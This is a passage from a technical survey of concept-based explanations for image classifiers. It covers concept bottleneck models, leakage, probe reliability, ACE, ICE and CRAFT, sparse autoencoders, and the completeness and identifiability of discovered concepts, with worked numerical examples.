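2.0 × 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5.

A user who sets "white throat" to 1 changes it to

2.0 × 0.9 − 1.5 × 1 = 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3.

If another species has a score of 1.0, the prediction switches to that species, and the user learns that the original prediction depended on the model's low score for a white throat.

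This kind of correction is possible because the attribute had a name before training, so the user knows what value it ought to have. The name also lets anyone label new photographs and compare the labels with the scores. It also lets people state the model's behaviour as a rule and check it against what they know about birds. Poeta and colleagues give the example "Beak → Parrot", which an ornithologist would reject for birds in general, since they all have beaks.

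Koh and colleagues simulated a user who always knows the right answer. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten attributes reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On CUB, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the part was visible. Accuracy improved substantially only after they corrected several groups, partly because they picked the groups at random. They call the CUB results optimistic, because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species do not all look alike.

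How the developer trained the model affects whether corrections help. The independent model gained most from corrections because its class layer had learned from true attribute values, but without corrections it was slightly worse than the other versions. When Koh and colleagues gave the attributes too little weight in a joint model for the x-rays, replacing its attribute scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse.

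Correcting an attribute also poses a technical problem in the joint and sequential CUB models, because their class layer receives the weighted sums before σ turns them into scores, and σ reaches 1 only at infinity. Koh and colleagues therefore set an attribute to "present" by using the 95th percentile of the sums in the training data, and to "absent" by using the 5th. When they fed the scores to the class layer instead, corrections worked better but the species error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

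### What the labels cost and what they describe

Condition 1 for an explanation is that a person can tell which property the concept stands for. A name helps a lot, but the network is trained on the labels, not the name, so the concept means whatever the annotators marked.

Labeling attributes takes a lot of work. CUB alone required about 330,000 answers from annotators. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, conclude that this effort keeps supervised methods from scaling, and Knab and colleagues observe that fully annotated datasets are rarely available in practice. TCAV needs far fewer labels, and some newer bottleneck models get theirs from language models. Koh and colleagues add that labeling may take little extra work where an expert already has to look at each image, as in medicine.

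Annotators also disagree, because a name like "hooked beak" doesn't define how curved the beak has to be. If six out of ten people call a beak hooked, a label of 1 doesn't record that the other four disagreed. In a user study in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), participants recognised only 57 to 72 per cent of the concepts that the dataset labelled as present, depending on how many they had to look for. Using experts doesn't remove the problem. The attribute values for the knee x-rays mostly come from a single radiologist, so the model learns that person's threshold for each attribute.

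Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to settle disagreements among CUB's labels within each species, but this may also have overwritten correct labels. Male red-winged blackbirds, for instance, are black and females are streaked brown, so a single color label for the species must be wrong for one sex.

The vote also weakens the evidence that CUB can provide, because after it a bird's species determines all 112 of its attribute labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) contrasts these class-level labels with those of the knee x-rays, where two images with the same grade can have different attributes. On CUB, a network that recognised the species from its overall appearance could get every attribute right without relying on the beak or the wings, and high concept accuracy can't rule this out.

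Two experiments that Sinha and Zhang describe suggest that models may predict an attribute without relying only on the part of the image that shows it. In one, saliency maps for individual attributes covered the right body part but also irrelevant areas such as the background. In the other, researchers masked the part of the image that showed an attribute, and the models still produced a score for it. The masking experiment is better evidence because saliency maps have their own problems. Training on CUB's voted labels encourages this behaviour because the labels don't depend on whether a part is visible.

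### Probes that depend on their examples

Condition 2 is that the score tracks the property. On CUB, linear probes reached about 91 per cent accuracy and bottleneck models about 97 per cent, but accuracy understates the gap. The 112 attributes describe alternative colours and shapes, and each bird has only a few of them. "Absent" is therefore usually the right answer, and a score that was always low would look accurate. The F1 score, which ignores correct "absent" answers, was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck models.

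Koh and colleagues conclude that developers who know which attributes people will want should train on them instead of hoping to find them later. Their argument is convincing on accuracy, although the comparison uses the voted labels, so it has the weakness just described.

Another problem is that a probe depends on the images used to fit it. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a classifier for 365 types of scene by fitting a simple model that predicts the network's output from the labelled objects in an image. They did this twice, once with images from the dataset ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

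They then learned concept activation vectors, as in TCAV, for 32 concepts that both datasets contain. The probes worked well within their own datasets, with a mean AUROC of 92 per cent on ADE20k and 88 per cent on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. For "rock" the similarity was −0.02. A third method, which names individual units inside the network, gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on the dataset. For example, it labelled one unit "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

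Two accurate probes can point in unrelated directions because a network may encode one property in several coordinates. Suppose hooked beaks have the embedding (1, 1) and other beaks (0, 0). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly, although the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0. If the gradient of the class score is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 2 along the first vector and −1 along the second. An analyst would conclude from the first vector that hooked beaks raise the score and from the second that they lower it.

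Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the two sets of images differ too much. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but admit that few labelled datasets exist. An analyst can at least repeat the probe on a second set of examples and distrust any result that changes.

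Their other experiment tested whether the concepts are easier to learn than the classes they explain. They reason that a network that calls a scene a bathroom because it contains a toilet should recognise toilets at least as well as bathrooms. They measured this with normalised average precision, which is high when images with a property rank above images without it, and which can be compared between rare and common properties. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, and the top five concepts in its explanation all scored lower, from 39.9 for "toilet" down to 9.6 for "screen door". The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 for the scenes, and on CUB it was 2.3 per cent for the attributes and 65.9 for the species.

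The CUB figure is consistent with the bottleneck models' 97 per cent accuracy. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted linear models to the features of a network that had been trained on other images and not on the attributes. Their figure is also an average precision, which, unlike accuracy, isn't raised by many easy "absent" answers.

They conclude that an explanation can only be correct if its concepts are easy to learn. That seems too strong, because a network can combine several unreliable cues into a reliable decision. If three independent cues are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). The class is then easier to predict than any of the concepts, even though the decision depends only on them. Still, with gaps as large as those for "screen door", it's fair to ask for direct evidence that the network uses the concept.

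### Scores that carry more than their attribute

A bottleneck can have accurate scores and still mislead. Suppose albatrosses and herring gulls both have hooked beaks, and a model learns to give the beak a score of 0.95 for albatrosses and 0.85 for gulls. Both scores are close to 1, so the attribute is right for every bird. But if the class layer computes

100 × score − 90,

the result is 5 for an albatross and −5 for a gull. The score for "hooked beak" has told the two species apart, although they do not differ in whether the beak is hooked. Such extra information in a concept score is called leakage.

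Correcting an attribute's score can make the model's prediction wrong. If a user sees that the gull has a hooked beak and sets that score to its true value of 1, the class score becomes 10 and the model now classifies the gull as an albatross.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the loss function, which rewards each unit for encoding its attribute but does not penalise it for encoding more. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire photograph. When the listed attributes do not fully determine the class, as is usual, the network can reduce its class loss by encoding extra information in the units.

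Their measure of leakage needs some attributes that the researchers keep off the model's list. Let N be such an attribute, C the labels of the listed attributes and Z the values in the bottleneck. The measure is

[H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N),

where H is the uncertainty about N in bits. Suppose "webbed feet" is off the list and half the birds have them, so that H(N) is 1 bit. If the listed labels reduce the uncertainty to 0.5 bits and the bottleneck values reduce it further to 0.3, the leakage is (0.5 − 0.3) / 1 = 20 per cent.

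On MPI3D, a set of pictures of a robot arm holding objects, the leakage was 28 per cent for an ordinary CBM and 35 per cent for a standard network with no attribute training. The CBM identified the object's shape with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Versions that blocked the leakage were only about 24 per cent accurate, so most of the CBM's accuracy came from information outside the listed attributes, which its explanation would leave out. On CUB the leakage was only 3.8 per cent for both the CBM and the standard network. This may be because the listed bird attributes already predict most of the withheld ones.

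**Hard scores.** The simplest remedy, which Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022, is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the class layer receives it. In the example, both birds then get exactly 1 and the class layer can't separate them. Rounded scores could still reveal the class if they were wrong in a systematic way, but comparing them with the labels would expose this, as long as the labels describe the individual image. Rounding reduced accuracy in Almudévar and colleagues' tests, where a version with hard scores identified 75.5 per cent of the CUB species, against 77.6 per cent for the ordinary CBM. Much of that loss may come from removing information that the explanation didn't show, which a bottleneck should remove anyway.

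**Concept embedding models.** In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced a model that computes two vectors per attribute, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the attribute's score. With a score of 0.9 and the vectors (2, 1) and (0, −1), the class layer receives 0.9 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (0, −1) = (1.8, 0.8). Setting the score to 1 changes this to (2, 1). Using vectors helps the model stay accurate when the list of attributes is too short. But the network computes both vectors from the photograph, so they can contain information about anything in it, and correcting the score doesn't remove that information from the vectors.

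Almudévar and colleagues report that concept embedding models generally retain the most extra information, but their figures are more mixed. On MPI3D the leakage was 43 per cent, more than in the standard network. On CUB it was 3.9 per cent, practically the same as for an ordinary CBM, and on two of the other datasets it was slightly lower than for the CBM.

To reduce leakage, Almudévar and colleagues add a term to the loss that makes each unit's value predictable from its attribute alone. For a yes-or-no attribute, the term pulls the weighted sum before σ towards 3 if the attribute is present and −3 if it is absent. In the example, the albatross's score of 0.95 corresponds to a sum of 2.9, and the gull's score of 0.85 to a sum of 1.7. Their squared distances from 3 are about 0.003 and 1.6, so the term acts almost entirely on the gull, moving its score towards the albatross's. The term also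 provides a natural value for corrections, since a person can set the sum to 3 to mark an attribute as present.

With a strong penalty, leakage on MPI3D fell to zero. On CUB it fell from 3.8 to 2.4 per cent, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. Species accuracy on CUB also fell, from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent, and concept accuracy from 96.3 to 95.8 per cent. Ordinary CBMs sometimes made more errors after users corrected many attributes. On the image datasets where leakage was a problem, corrections helped models with a weak or medium penalty the most, so a moderate penalty looks like the better choice.

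In practice nobody has labels for the attributes missing from the list, so a developer can't compute this leakage measure directly. Almudévar and colleagues tested substitutes that need only labels for the listed attributes. One checks whether the bottleneck values are more strongly related to each other than the labels are. Its rank correlation with the measured leakage was between 0.66 and 0.90 across five datasets, which is good enough for comparing models. They also cite two other works from 2025, by Parisini and colleagues and by Makonnen and colleagues, that measure leakage with quantities from information theory.

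*Concept frustration*, from 2026, uses a similar idea. It takes the difference between the covariances of the predicted attributes (how they vary together) and the true covariances, and divides the size of that difference by the size of the true covariances. If two attributes have variance 1 and a true covariance of 0.2, but the model's scores have a covariance of 0.6, the result is about 0.39. The paper calls this measure semantic fidelity, which is confusing because 0 is the best value.

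### Attributes missing from the list

Condition 3, that the output depends on the score in the way the explanation shows, holds by construction in a CBM without leakage. But a CBM is built on the assumption that the listed attributes cover everything in the photograph that bears on the class. If two species share all their listed attributes, a model with hard scores must give them the same class scores. According to Knab and colleagues, information missing from the list either is lost, which lowers accuracy, or leaks through the scores, which makes the explanation less reliable.

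TCAV has no such effect on the network, but an incomplete list can still mislead its user. A user who gets a high result for "hooked beak" learns nothing about open water unless they also test for it. Bjøru and colleagues count strategically restricting an explanation's scope as a form of bias. The same distortion can arise by accident when an analyst tests only the properties an ornithologist would consider.

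One response is to add unlabeled units next to the attributes to carry the information they miss. Another is to add a side channel that leads directly from the photograph to the class. Both can restore accuracy, but Koh and colleagues point out that a side channel may also carry information about a listed attribute. A user who corrects "white throat" in the bottleneck then changes only part of the information about the throat that the model uses.

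*Concept frustration* looks for signs that an attribute is missing. The idea is that an unlisted property can relate to two listed ones in a way that contradicts how those two relate to each other, as when two friends disagree about a third person. In formal terms, let q₁ and q₂ be the directions of two listed attributes in the latent space and d a direction found without labels. The three are frustrated if

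sign(sim(q₁, q₂)) ≠ sign(sim(q₁, d) × sim(q₂, d)).

The paper's example from CUB is telling gulls from terns. Among these birds, white upperparts and a gull-like shape tend to occur together. A solid wing pattern tends to occur with white upperparts but without the gull-like shape. The left side of the formula is therefore positive, while the right side is negative because it multiplies a positive number by a negative one and takes the sign, so the three attributes are frustrated.

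The similarity here is not the ordinary cosine. For a single image it is proportional to

(∇l · q₁)(∇l · q₂),

where l is the score of a separate classifier trained on the same embeddings. Each factor is a sensitivity of the kind TCAV uses. Two directions therefore count as similar if small steps along them push the prediction the same way. The method averages this product over images near the boundary between the classes and rescales it to lie between −1 and 1. In the paper's experiments, this similarity detected frustration and the cosine similarity did not.

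A missing attribute can help or hurt a bottleneck, depending on how it relates to the listed ones. The paper derives a formula for the best possible accuracy when all the variables follow normal distributions and combine linearly. In the simplest case there is one listed attribute with variance 1 and one missing attribute. Both count equally towards the class, their covariance is b, and the part of the class score that the listed attribute can't predict also has variance 1. The formula then becomes

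accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(|1 + b|) / π.

If the attributes are unrelated, b is 0 and the accuracy is 75 per cent. With b = 0.5 it rises to 81 per cent, because the listed attribute partly stands in for the missing one. With b = −0.5 it falls to 65 per cent, because a high value of the listed attribute tends to come with a low value of the missing one, so the two cancel out.

In 600 simulated datasets, concept bottleneck models (CBMs) were less accurate when the missing attributes conflicted with the listed ones than when they reinforced them. An unrestricted network's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two settings, so the task itself was no harder.

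The evidence from real data is weaker. For gulls and terns, frustration between the first two attributes was higher when the model's list left out the wing pattern, and a similar test on sarcastic headlines gave the same result. Both differences were only just significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers had picked three attributes that they knew to be in conflict and then hidden one. The experiments therefore show that frustration can rise when a known attribute is missing. The measure would be more useful for finding an unknown one, but someone would still have to work out what the direction that reveals the gap represents and label photographs for it before adding it to the list.

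## Clusters and directions found in the latent space

Concept discovery methods don't need a list of attributes, so they can find properties that nobody thought to test. They search a trained network's embeddings for clusters or directions that recur across many images, and people then have to work out what these represent.

### Sorting image segments into groups

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which finds concepts for one class of a trained image classifier at a time. To explain the class "police van", it takes about 50 photographs of police vans and goes through four steps:

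1. Cut each photograph into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse segments tend to contain whole objects, and the fine ones parts and textures. This gives 145 segments per photograph, or 7,250 in total.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size and compute its embedding at a late layer.
3. Group the embeddings with k-means and discard the segments that lie far from the centre of their group.
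4. Score each group with TCAV, using its segments as the examples of the concept.

Step 3 relies on earlier findings that distances in the late layers of such networks match human judgments of image similarity fairly well. Discarding outliers removes segments that don't recur. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so its segments form a group, but a patch of grass from a single photograph is discarded.

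For police vans, the groups that mattered most included the tyres and the police lettering, and asphalt was unimportant. For basketball, the group showing the players' jerseys mattered most, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked. Few people would have listed jerseys as an attribute for recognising basketball, so this example shows how discovery can add concepts that people would miss.

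ACE assigns each segment to one cluster or discards it. Both steps lose some information about the photograph, and ACE cannot measure how much.

### Splitting activations into parts

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduces ICE, a method designed to make that loss measurable. Instead of cutting up the photograph, ICE uses the vectors that many image classifiers already compute for each region of it. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the last layer that does this produces 49 vectors per photograph, one for each cell of a 7 × 7 grid, and each vector has 2,048 numbers.

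ICE collects these vectors from many photographs of one class and looks for a small number of directions, say 25, whose weighted sums can approximate all the vectors. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), in which neither the weights nor the directions contain negative numbers. NMF suits these networks because their activation functions usually return no negative numbers either.

Each direction is a concept. To show what it might represent, ICE picks the training photographs in which the direction has the highest average weight and highlights the regions where the weight is high.

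*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF, with three additions listed in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). It can split a concept that mixes several things into sub-concepts by factorising again at an earlier layer. It estimates a concept's importance from how much the class score varies when the concept's weight varies. It also draws a separate map for each concept to show users where in the photograph the network found it.

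In one example, a classifier labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT produces one map for a concept that looks like dirt and another for a concept that looks like ski pants. Photographs of shovels often contain dirt, and people who clear snow from a driveway often wear ski pants, which helps explain the mistake. CRAFT returns only the directions, and the researchers named them "dirt" and "ski pants" based on their interpretation of the example images.

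### Sparse autoencoders

The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more properties than its embedding has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. If it's true, 25 directions are far too few, and a better dictionary would contain thousands, of which only a handful apply to any one input.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary. It takes an embedding z and computes

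u = ReLU(W(z − b)), ẑ = Du + b,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The vector u has one number per concept, and the columns of the matrix D are the concepts' directions. Training adjusts W, D and b to bring the reconstruction ẑ close to z while keeping most of the numbers in u at 0. Some versions add a penalty on the size of u. Others, called TopK, keep only the K largest numbers and set the rest to 0.

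Researchers developed the method for language models and later applied it to image models. A trained autoencoder finds the concepts in a new image with one matrix multiplication, while ICE has to solve a small optimisation problem for each image.

### One formula, different codes

All these methods approximate an embedding by a weighted sum:

z ≈ u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + uₖdₖ.

The vectors d₁ to dₖ are the entries of a dictionary, and the numbers u₁ to uₖ are the code of the embedding. The autoencoder also adds the constant b. Lee and colleagues note that k-means and NMF are cases of matrix factorisation. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, is another case. The methods differ mainly in the codes they allow.

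| Method | Codes allowed |
|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | One number is 1 and the rest are 0 |
| PCA | Any numbers, positive or negative |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | Zero or positive numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder | Zero or positive numbers, most of them 0 |

Suppose the dictionary has the entries (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the network computes the activation (3, 1). With non-negative codes, the fit is exact:

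2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1).

K-means can assign an activation to only one entry. The squared distance from (3, 1) to (1, 0) is 4 + 1 = 5, and to (1, 1) it is 4 + 0 = 4, so k-means assigns the activation to (1, 1), with a squared error of 4.

Allowing negative codes would make the dictionary even more flexible. The activation (1, 3) equals −2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1), whereas the best non-negative code is 0 and 2, which gives (2, 2) and a squared error of 2. But negative codes can be hard to interpret. If the concept is "stripes", it isn't clear what a photograph with minus two units of them would look like.

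Zhang and colleagues compared the three simpler methods on two ResNet-50 classifiers, one for everyday objects and one for the birds of CUB. They replaced the network's activations with each method's reconstruction of them and checked whether the predictions stayed the same. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means was clearly worst.

"Cluster" is an accurate name for the concepts ACE finds, since each segment belongs to one group, but a loose one for the concepts of ICE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders. The activation (3, 1), for example, contains two units of one entry and one unit of the other, so it doesn't belong to either entry's group. It is better to think of the entries as directions.

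### Completeness and its bounds

A set of concepts is complete if the model's output can be recovered from the concept scores. In 2020, Yeh and colleagues measured completeness by how accurately a classifier can predict the true labels from the concepts. Kůr and colleagues instead ask how well the concepts recover the original model's outputs, including its mistakes, which is better suited to explaining that model.

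They distinguish three errors, each a root mean square over many inputs:

- **Reconstruction error:** the distance between the embedding and its reconstruction from the code.
- **Fidelity error:** the difference between the model's original output and the output it gives when its last part, g, receives the reconstruction.
- **Completeness error:** the smallest error that any function could achieve in predicting the model's output from the code alone.

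The completeness error can't exceed the fidelity error, because rebuilding the embedding and passing it through g is one way to predict the output from the code, and the best way must be at least as good.

The fidelity error, in turn, can't exceed the reconstruction error multiplied by a constant. The constant is the most that the output of g can change when its input moves by a distance of 1.

Suppose the class score is z₁ + 2z₂ and k-means assigns both (3, 1) and (1, 1) to the entry (1, 1). The true scores are 5 and 3, but the reconstruction gives 3 for both. The errors are 2 and 0, so the fidelity error is √((4 + 0) / 2) = 1.41. The best single prediction for this code is 4, which is off by 1 each time, so the completeness error is 1. The reconstruction error is also 1.41, and multiplying it by the constant √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 gives an upper bound of 3.16. The fidelity error therefore lies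 between the completeness error and the upper bound (1 ≤ 1.41 ≤ 3.16).

Kůr and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to check how tight the bounds are, with dictionaries of 5, 25 and 50 entries. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound at the final embedding and about a tenth at the earlier layer, which has 49 vectors per photograph. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affect the class scores, and at the earlier layer some of it cancelled out when the network averaged the 49 vectors. A small reconstruction error therefore guarantees that the concepts are nearly complete, but they may be nearly complete even when the error is large.

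Complete concepts can still be impossible to interpret. If we declare each of the 2,048 coordinates of an embedding to be a concept, the reconstruction is perfect and all three errors are zero, but we have learned nothing. A single concept equal to the class score for "black-footed albatross" also recovers that output exactly, but it only restates the prediction it is supposed to explain.

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) list alignment with human concepts as a requirement separate from completeness in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*. Their model, LCBM, discovers its concepts during training, so it is explainable by design. Its loss function trains the concepts to reconstruct the image and predict the class, and pushes each concept to be active in a preset share of images, such as 20 per cent. They present this last term as the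 one that promotes alignment. This is optimistic, because a concept can be active in 20 per cent of images without corresponding to anything a person would recognise.

LCBM also computes a vector for each concept and uses it to set the concept's weight in each prediction. As with concept embedding models, these vectors can carry information that the concept's score doesn't show.

### Can people tell what a concept shows?

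Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE on condition 1, whether people can tell what a concept stands for, in two experiments with 30 participants each.

In the intruder test, participants saw six images, five from one concept and one from elsewhere, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 99 per cent of the time for ACE's groups and 97 per cent for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. ACE's slight lead probably means little, because ACE removes outliers, which makes its groups unusually uniform.

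In the naming test, participants first chose which set was more meaningful, four segments of one concept or four random segments from the same class. They chose the concept 95.6 per cent of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56 per cent of them used the most frequent word or a synonym, and the two most frequent words accounted for 77 per cent of the answers.

An intruder test measures whether the images in a group look alike. Seeing this is easier than saying what the images have in common, which helps explain the gap between 99 and 56 per cent. A person could spot a desert lizard among five seabirds without knowing which property the seabirds were meant to show. In one of the naming questions, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These answers are close, but they lead to different predictions about a photograph of someone seen from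 behind.

Zhang and colleagues used a harder matching task to compare NMF with PCA and k-means. Participants saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to. They also gave each concept a name of one or two words, so the researchers could measure how much the names agreed. NMF's concepts were the most interpretable of the three, which supports using non-negative codes even though PCA preserves predictions slightly better. The k-means version in this study grouped the network's activations instead of image segments, so it only approximated ACE.

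Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT's explanations help people predict what a classifier will do, and found that they helped significantly in two of three scenarios. This is a more demanding test than naming the concepts, because a user could recognise every concept and still misunderstand how the classifier uses it.

De Santis and colleagues ran a study with 72 participants, who looked for intruders, picked the image that best represented a concept and named sets of images. Participants found LCBM's concepts more intuitive than those of the competing models.

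### Does the score track the property?

Once an analyst has named a concept, they can test condition 2 by comparing the concept's score with labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this systematically in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained autoencoders on the embeddings of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and compared the dictionary entries with the 312 attributes of CUB and the object labels of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

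They count an entry as active if its code is above 0. For each attribute, they look for the entry whose activity agrees best with the labels, or for a small set of entries that together agree better. A set counts as active if any of its entries is. Suppose ten birds have striped breasts. One entry is active for six of them, another is active for the remaining four, and neither is active for any other bird. The entries have F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.57 alone, and 1 as a set.

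This rule works when an autoencoder has divided a property into separate cases, but not when it has divided the property into components. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a "striped belly" split between one entry for stripes and another for the belly. Detecting a striped belly would require both entries to be active, but their rule would also accept a bird with striped wings.

Larger dictionaries have more entries that can match an attribute by chance, and even an untrained autoencoder with random weights got better matches as its dictionary grew. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained autoencoder's score from those of the trained ones. The remaining scores were well above zero but below those of linear probes trained on the labels, so the individual entries recover only part of the attribute information in the embeddings.

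An entry can still match a concept only because of other things that often appear with it in the photographs. The entry that best matched "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes in general, and one of its four strongest images contained no visible ball. To separate a property from what usually appears with it, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one respect. For synCUB, an image generator changed one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, and left the rest of the photograph unchanged. For synCOCO, it removed one kind of object from a scene. After checking the pairs, the researchers kept 2,933 of birds and 2,534 of scenes.

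An entry that encodes spots should switch on when spots appear. The score for the added attribute is the share of pairs in which its entries switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. Suppose the entries for "spotted" switch on in 50 per cent of pairs and off in 10 per cent, which gives 0.4, while the entries for "solid" switch on in 10 per cent and off in 40 per cent, which gives −0.3. The overall score is the first number minus the second, or 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. Its maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where nothing is added.

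Autoencoders that matched the labels better did not always respond better to the edits. With TopK autoencoders on CLIP's bird embeddings, the match with the labels improved up to a dictionary size of 2,048 entries, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. On the scenes, a better match did not generally mean a better response, and when Klotz and colleagues used one entry per object, the relation was negative. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

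Klotz and colleagues also measured how often an edit switched entries for attributes it was not meant to change. This happened in 12 per cent of cases for the scenes and 21 per cent for the birds. They consider these rates low, but 21 per cent is a lot for a user who wants to rely on a single concept score. Some of the switches may come from flawed edits, because when they re-checked 150 bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter, they rejected 10.7 per cent.

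Other failures concerned the attributes themselves. Three of the four strongest images for "orange upperparts" showed birds with orange underparts, so the entries captured the colour but not its place on the body. For "purple underparts", which few birds in CUB have, none of the four images showed the attribute.

These results provide little information about entries that match no attribute. An entry for open water would look like a failure because CUB has no label for water, but it could be the entry an analyst most needs to know about.

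### Does the output depend on the concept?

Ghorbani and colleagues tested condition 3, dependence, by adding and removing image segments. Showing the network only the segments of the five most important concepts restored about 80 per cent of its original accuracy. Removing those segments made it misclassify more than 80 per cent of the photographs it had classified correctly. They also pasted segments of the top four concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of 100 classes, including zebras, the network recognised the class in more than 80 per cent of these collages. With 1,000 possible classes, random guessing would be correct 0.1 per cent of the time.

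This is good evidence that the segments matter, but weaker evidence for any name an analyst gives them. Removing a jersey removes its colour, texture and number together. This is a milder form of the difficulty with saliency maps, where several properties share one location. Removing the jersey also leaves a hole of a kind that was not in the training data.

ICE can say more, because it works at the last layer, where the rest of the computation is a weighted sum. With the class score z₁ + 2z₂, the entry (1, 0) has a weight of 1 and the entry (1, 1) has a weight of 3. For the activation (3, 1), the contributions are

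2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5,

which is exactly the class score. If the reconstruction isn't exact, the part that it misses also counts towards the class, but it doesn't appear in the explanation.

When accurate explanations are important, Zhang and colleagues suggest discarding the network's final layers and classifying with the reconstructed activations instead. The explanation would then describe the model exactly, since the two would be the same. With 30 or more concepts, the replacement lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent for NMF and PCA. Rudin prefers the same solution, though Zhang and colleagues arrived at it from post-hoc methods.

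At earlier layers, the rest of the network is no longer a weighted sum, so a concept's importance depends on the measure used. Kůr and colleagues compare three common rules. Insertion adds one concept to an empty code and records the change in the output. Occlusion removes one concept from the full code and records the change. Gradient-times-input multiplies each concept's value in the code by the output's sensitivity to that value.

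Suppose the output is max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 2) and the code is (2, 1), so the output is 1. Insertion gives both concepts 0, because neither alone raises the output above 0. Occlusion gives each 1, because removing either one reduces the output to 0. Gradient-times-input gives 2 and 1. The totals are 0, 2 and 3, none of which equals the output.

When only a weighted sum follows the code, all three rules give the same values, which add up to the reconstructed output. In an experiment with a nonlinear decoder, the totals from occlusion differed from that output by 0.87 to 4.46 on average, and those from gradient-times-input by 0.06 to 0.25. Kůr and colleagues also prove a bound on this error, but it was hundreds of times larger than the errors they observed, so it is of little practical use.

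### One network, several dictionaries

The earlier dictionary, with entries (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a second one, with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), both reconstruct (3, 1) exactly with non-negative codes. With the second dictionary, the code is 3 and 1, the class weights are 1 and 2, and the contributions are 3 and 2. The direction (1, 0) now contributes 3 out of 5, up from 2 out of 5 with the first dictionary. This makes it the more important of the two concepts, although neither the network nor the photograph has changed.

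Concepts are identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions allow only one answer, apart from the concepts' order and scale. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2023), Leemann and colleagues showed that classical methods such as PCA and independent component analysis can recover the true concepts if the concepts vary independently and don't follow a normal distribution. The second condition is needed because independent normal variables of equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so the data can't be used to determine which axes are the right ones.

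Independence is a strong assumption for photographs. Hooked beaks and open water occur together because albatrosses live at sea. For such cases, Leemann and colleagues proposed two methods that also rely on how concepts affect the image, for instance by assuming that different concepts change different parts of it. Their methods matched the known concepts up to 29 per cent better than competing methods did. But an analyst who doesn't know the concepts can't easily check whether these assumptions hold.

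Sparsity is another way to narrow down the possible codes. With the three entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (3, 1) has the codes (3, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), among others. Of these two, the second has the lower penalty if the penalty is the sum of the numbers in the code, which is 3 rather than 4. Both codes satisfy a limit of two active entries.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Component Analysis* that sparsity guarantees a unique answer only under ideal conditions. With limited data and imperfect training, several sparse dictionaries may fit equally well, and some may capture noise.

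Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. On one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with about 131,000 entries shared only 30 per cent of them between runs. TopK autoencoders depended more on the starting weights than those with a penalty on the codes. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down the activations but should not be treated as a list of the features the model actually uses.

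This is more serious than a difference between two trained networks, because here the network is the same and only the explanation changes.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. They matched entries from different runs and, with suitable design choices, reached an average similarity of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on a language model. They argue that researchers should routinely report this consistency. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because average similarity and the share of matching entries are different measures. A user who relies on one particular entry still needs to know whether that entry reappears in other runs.

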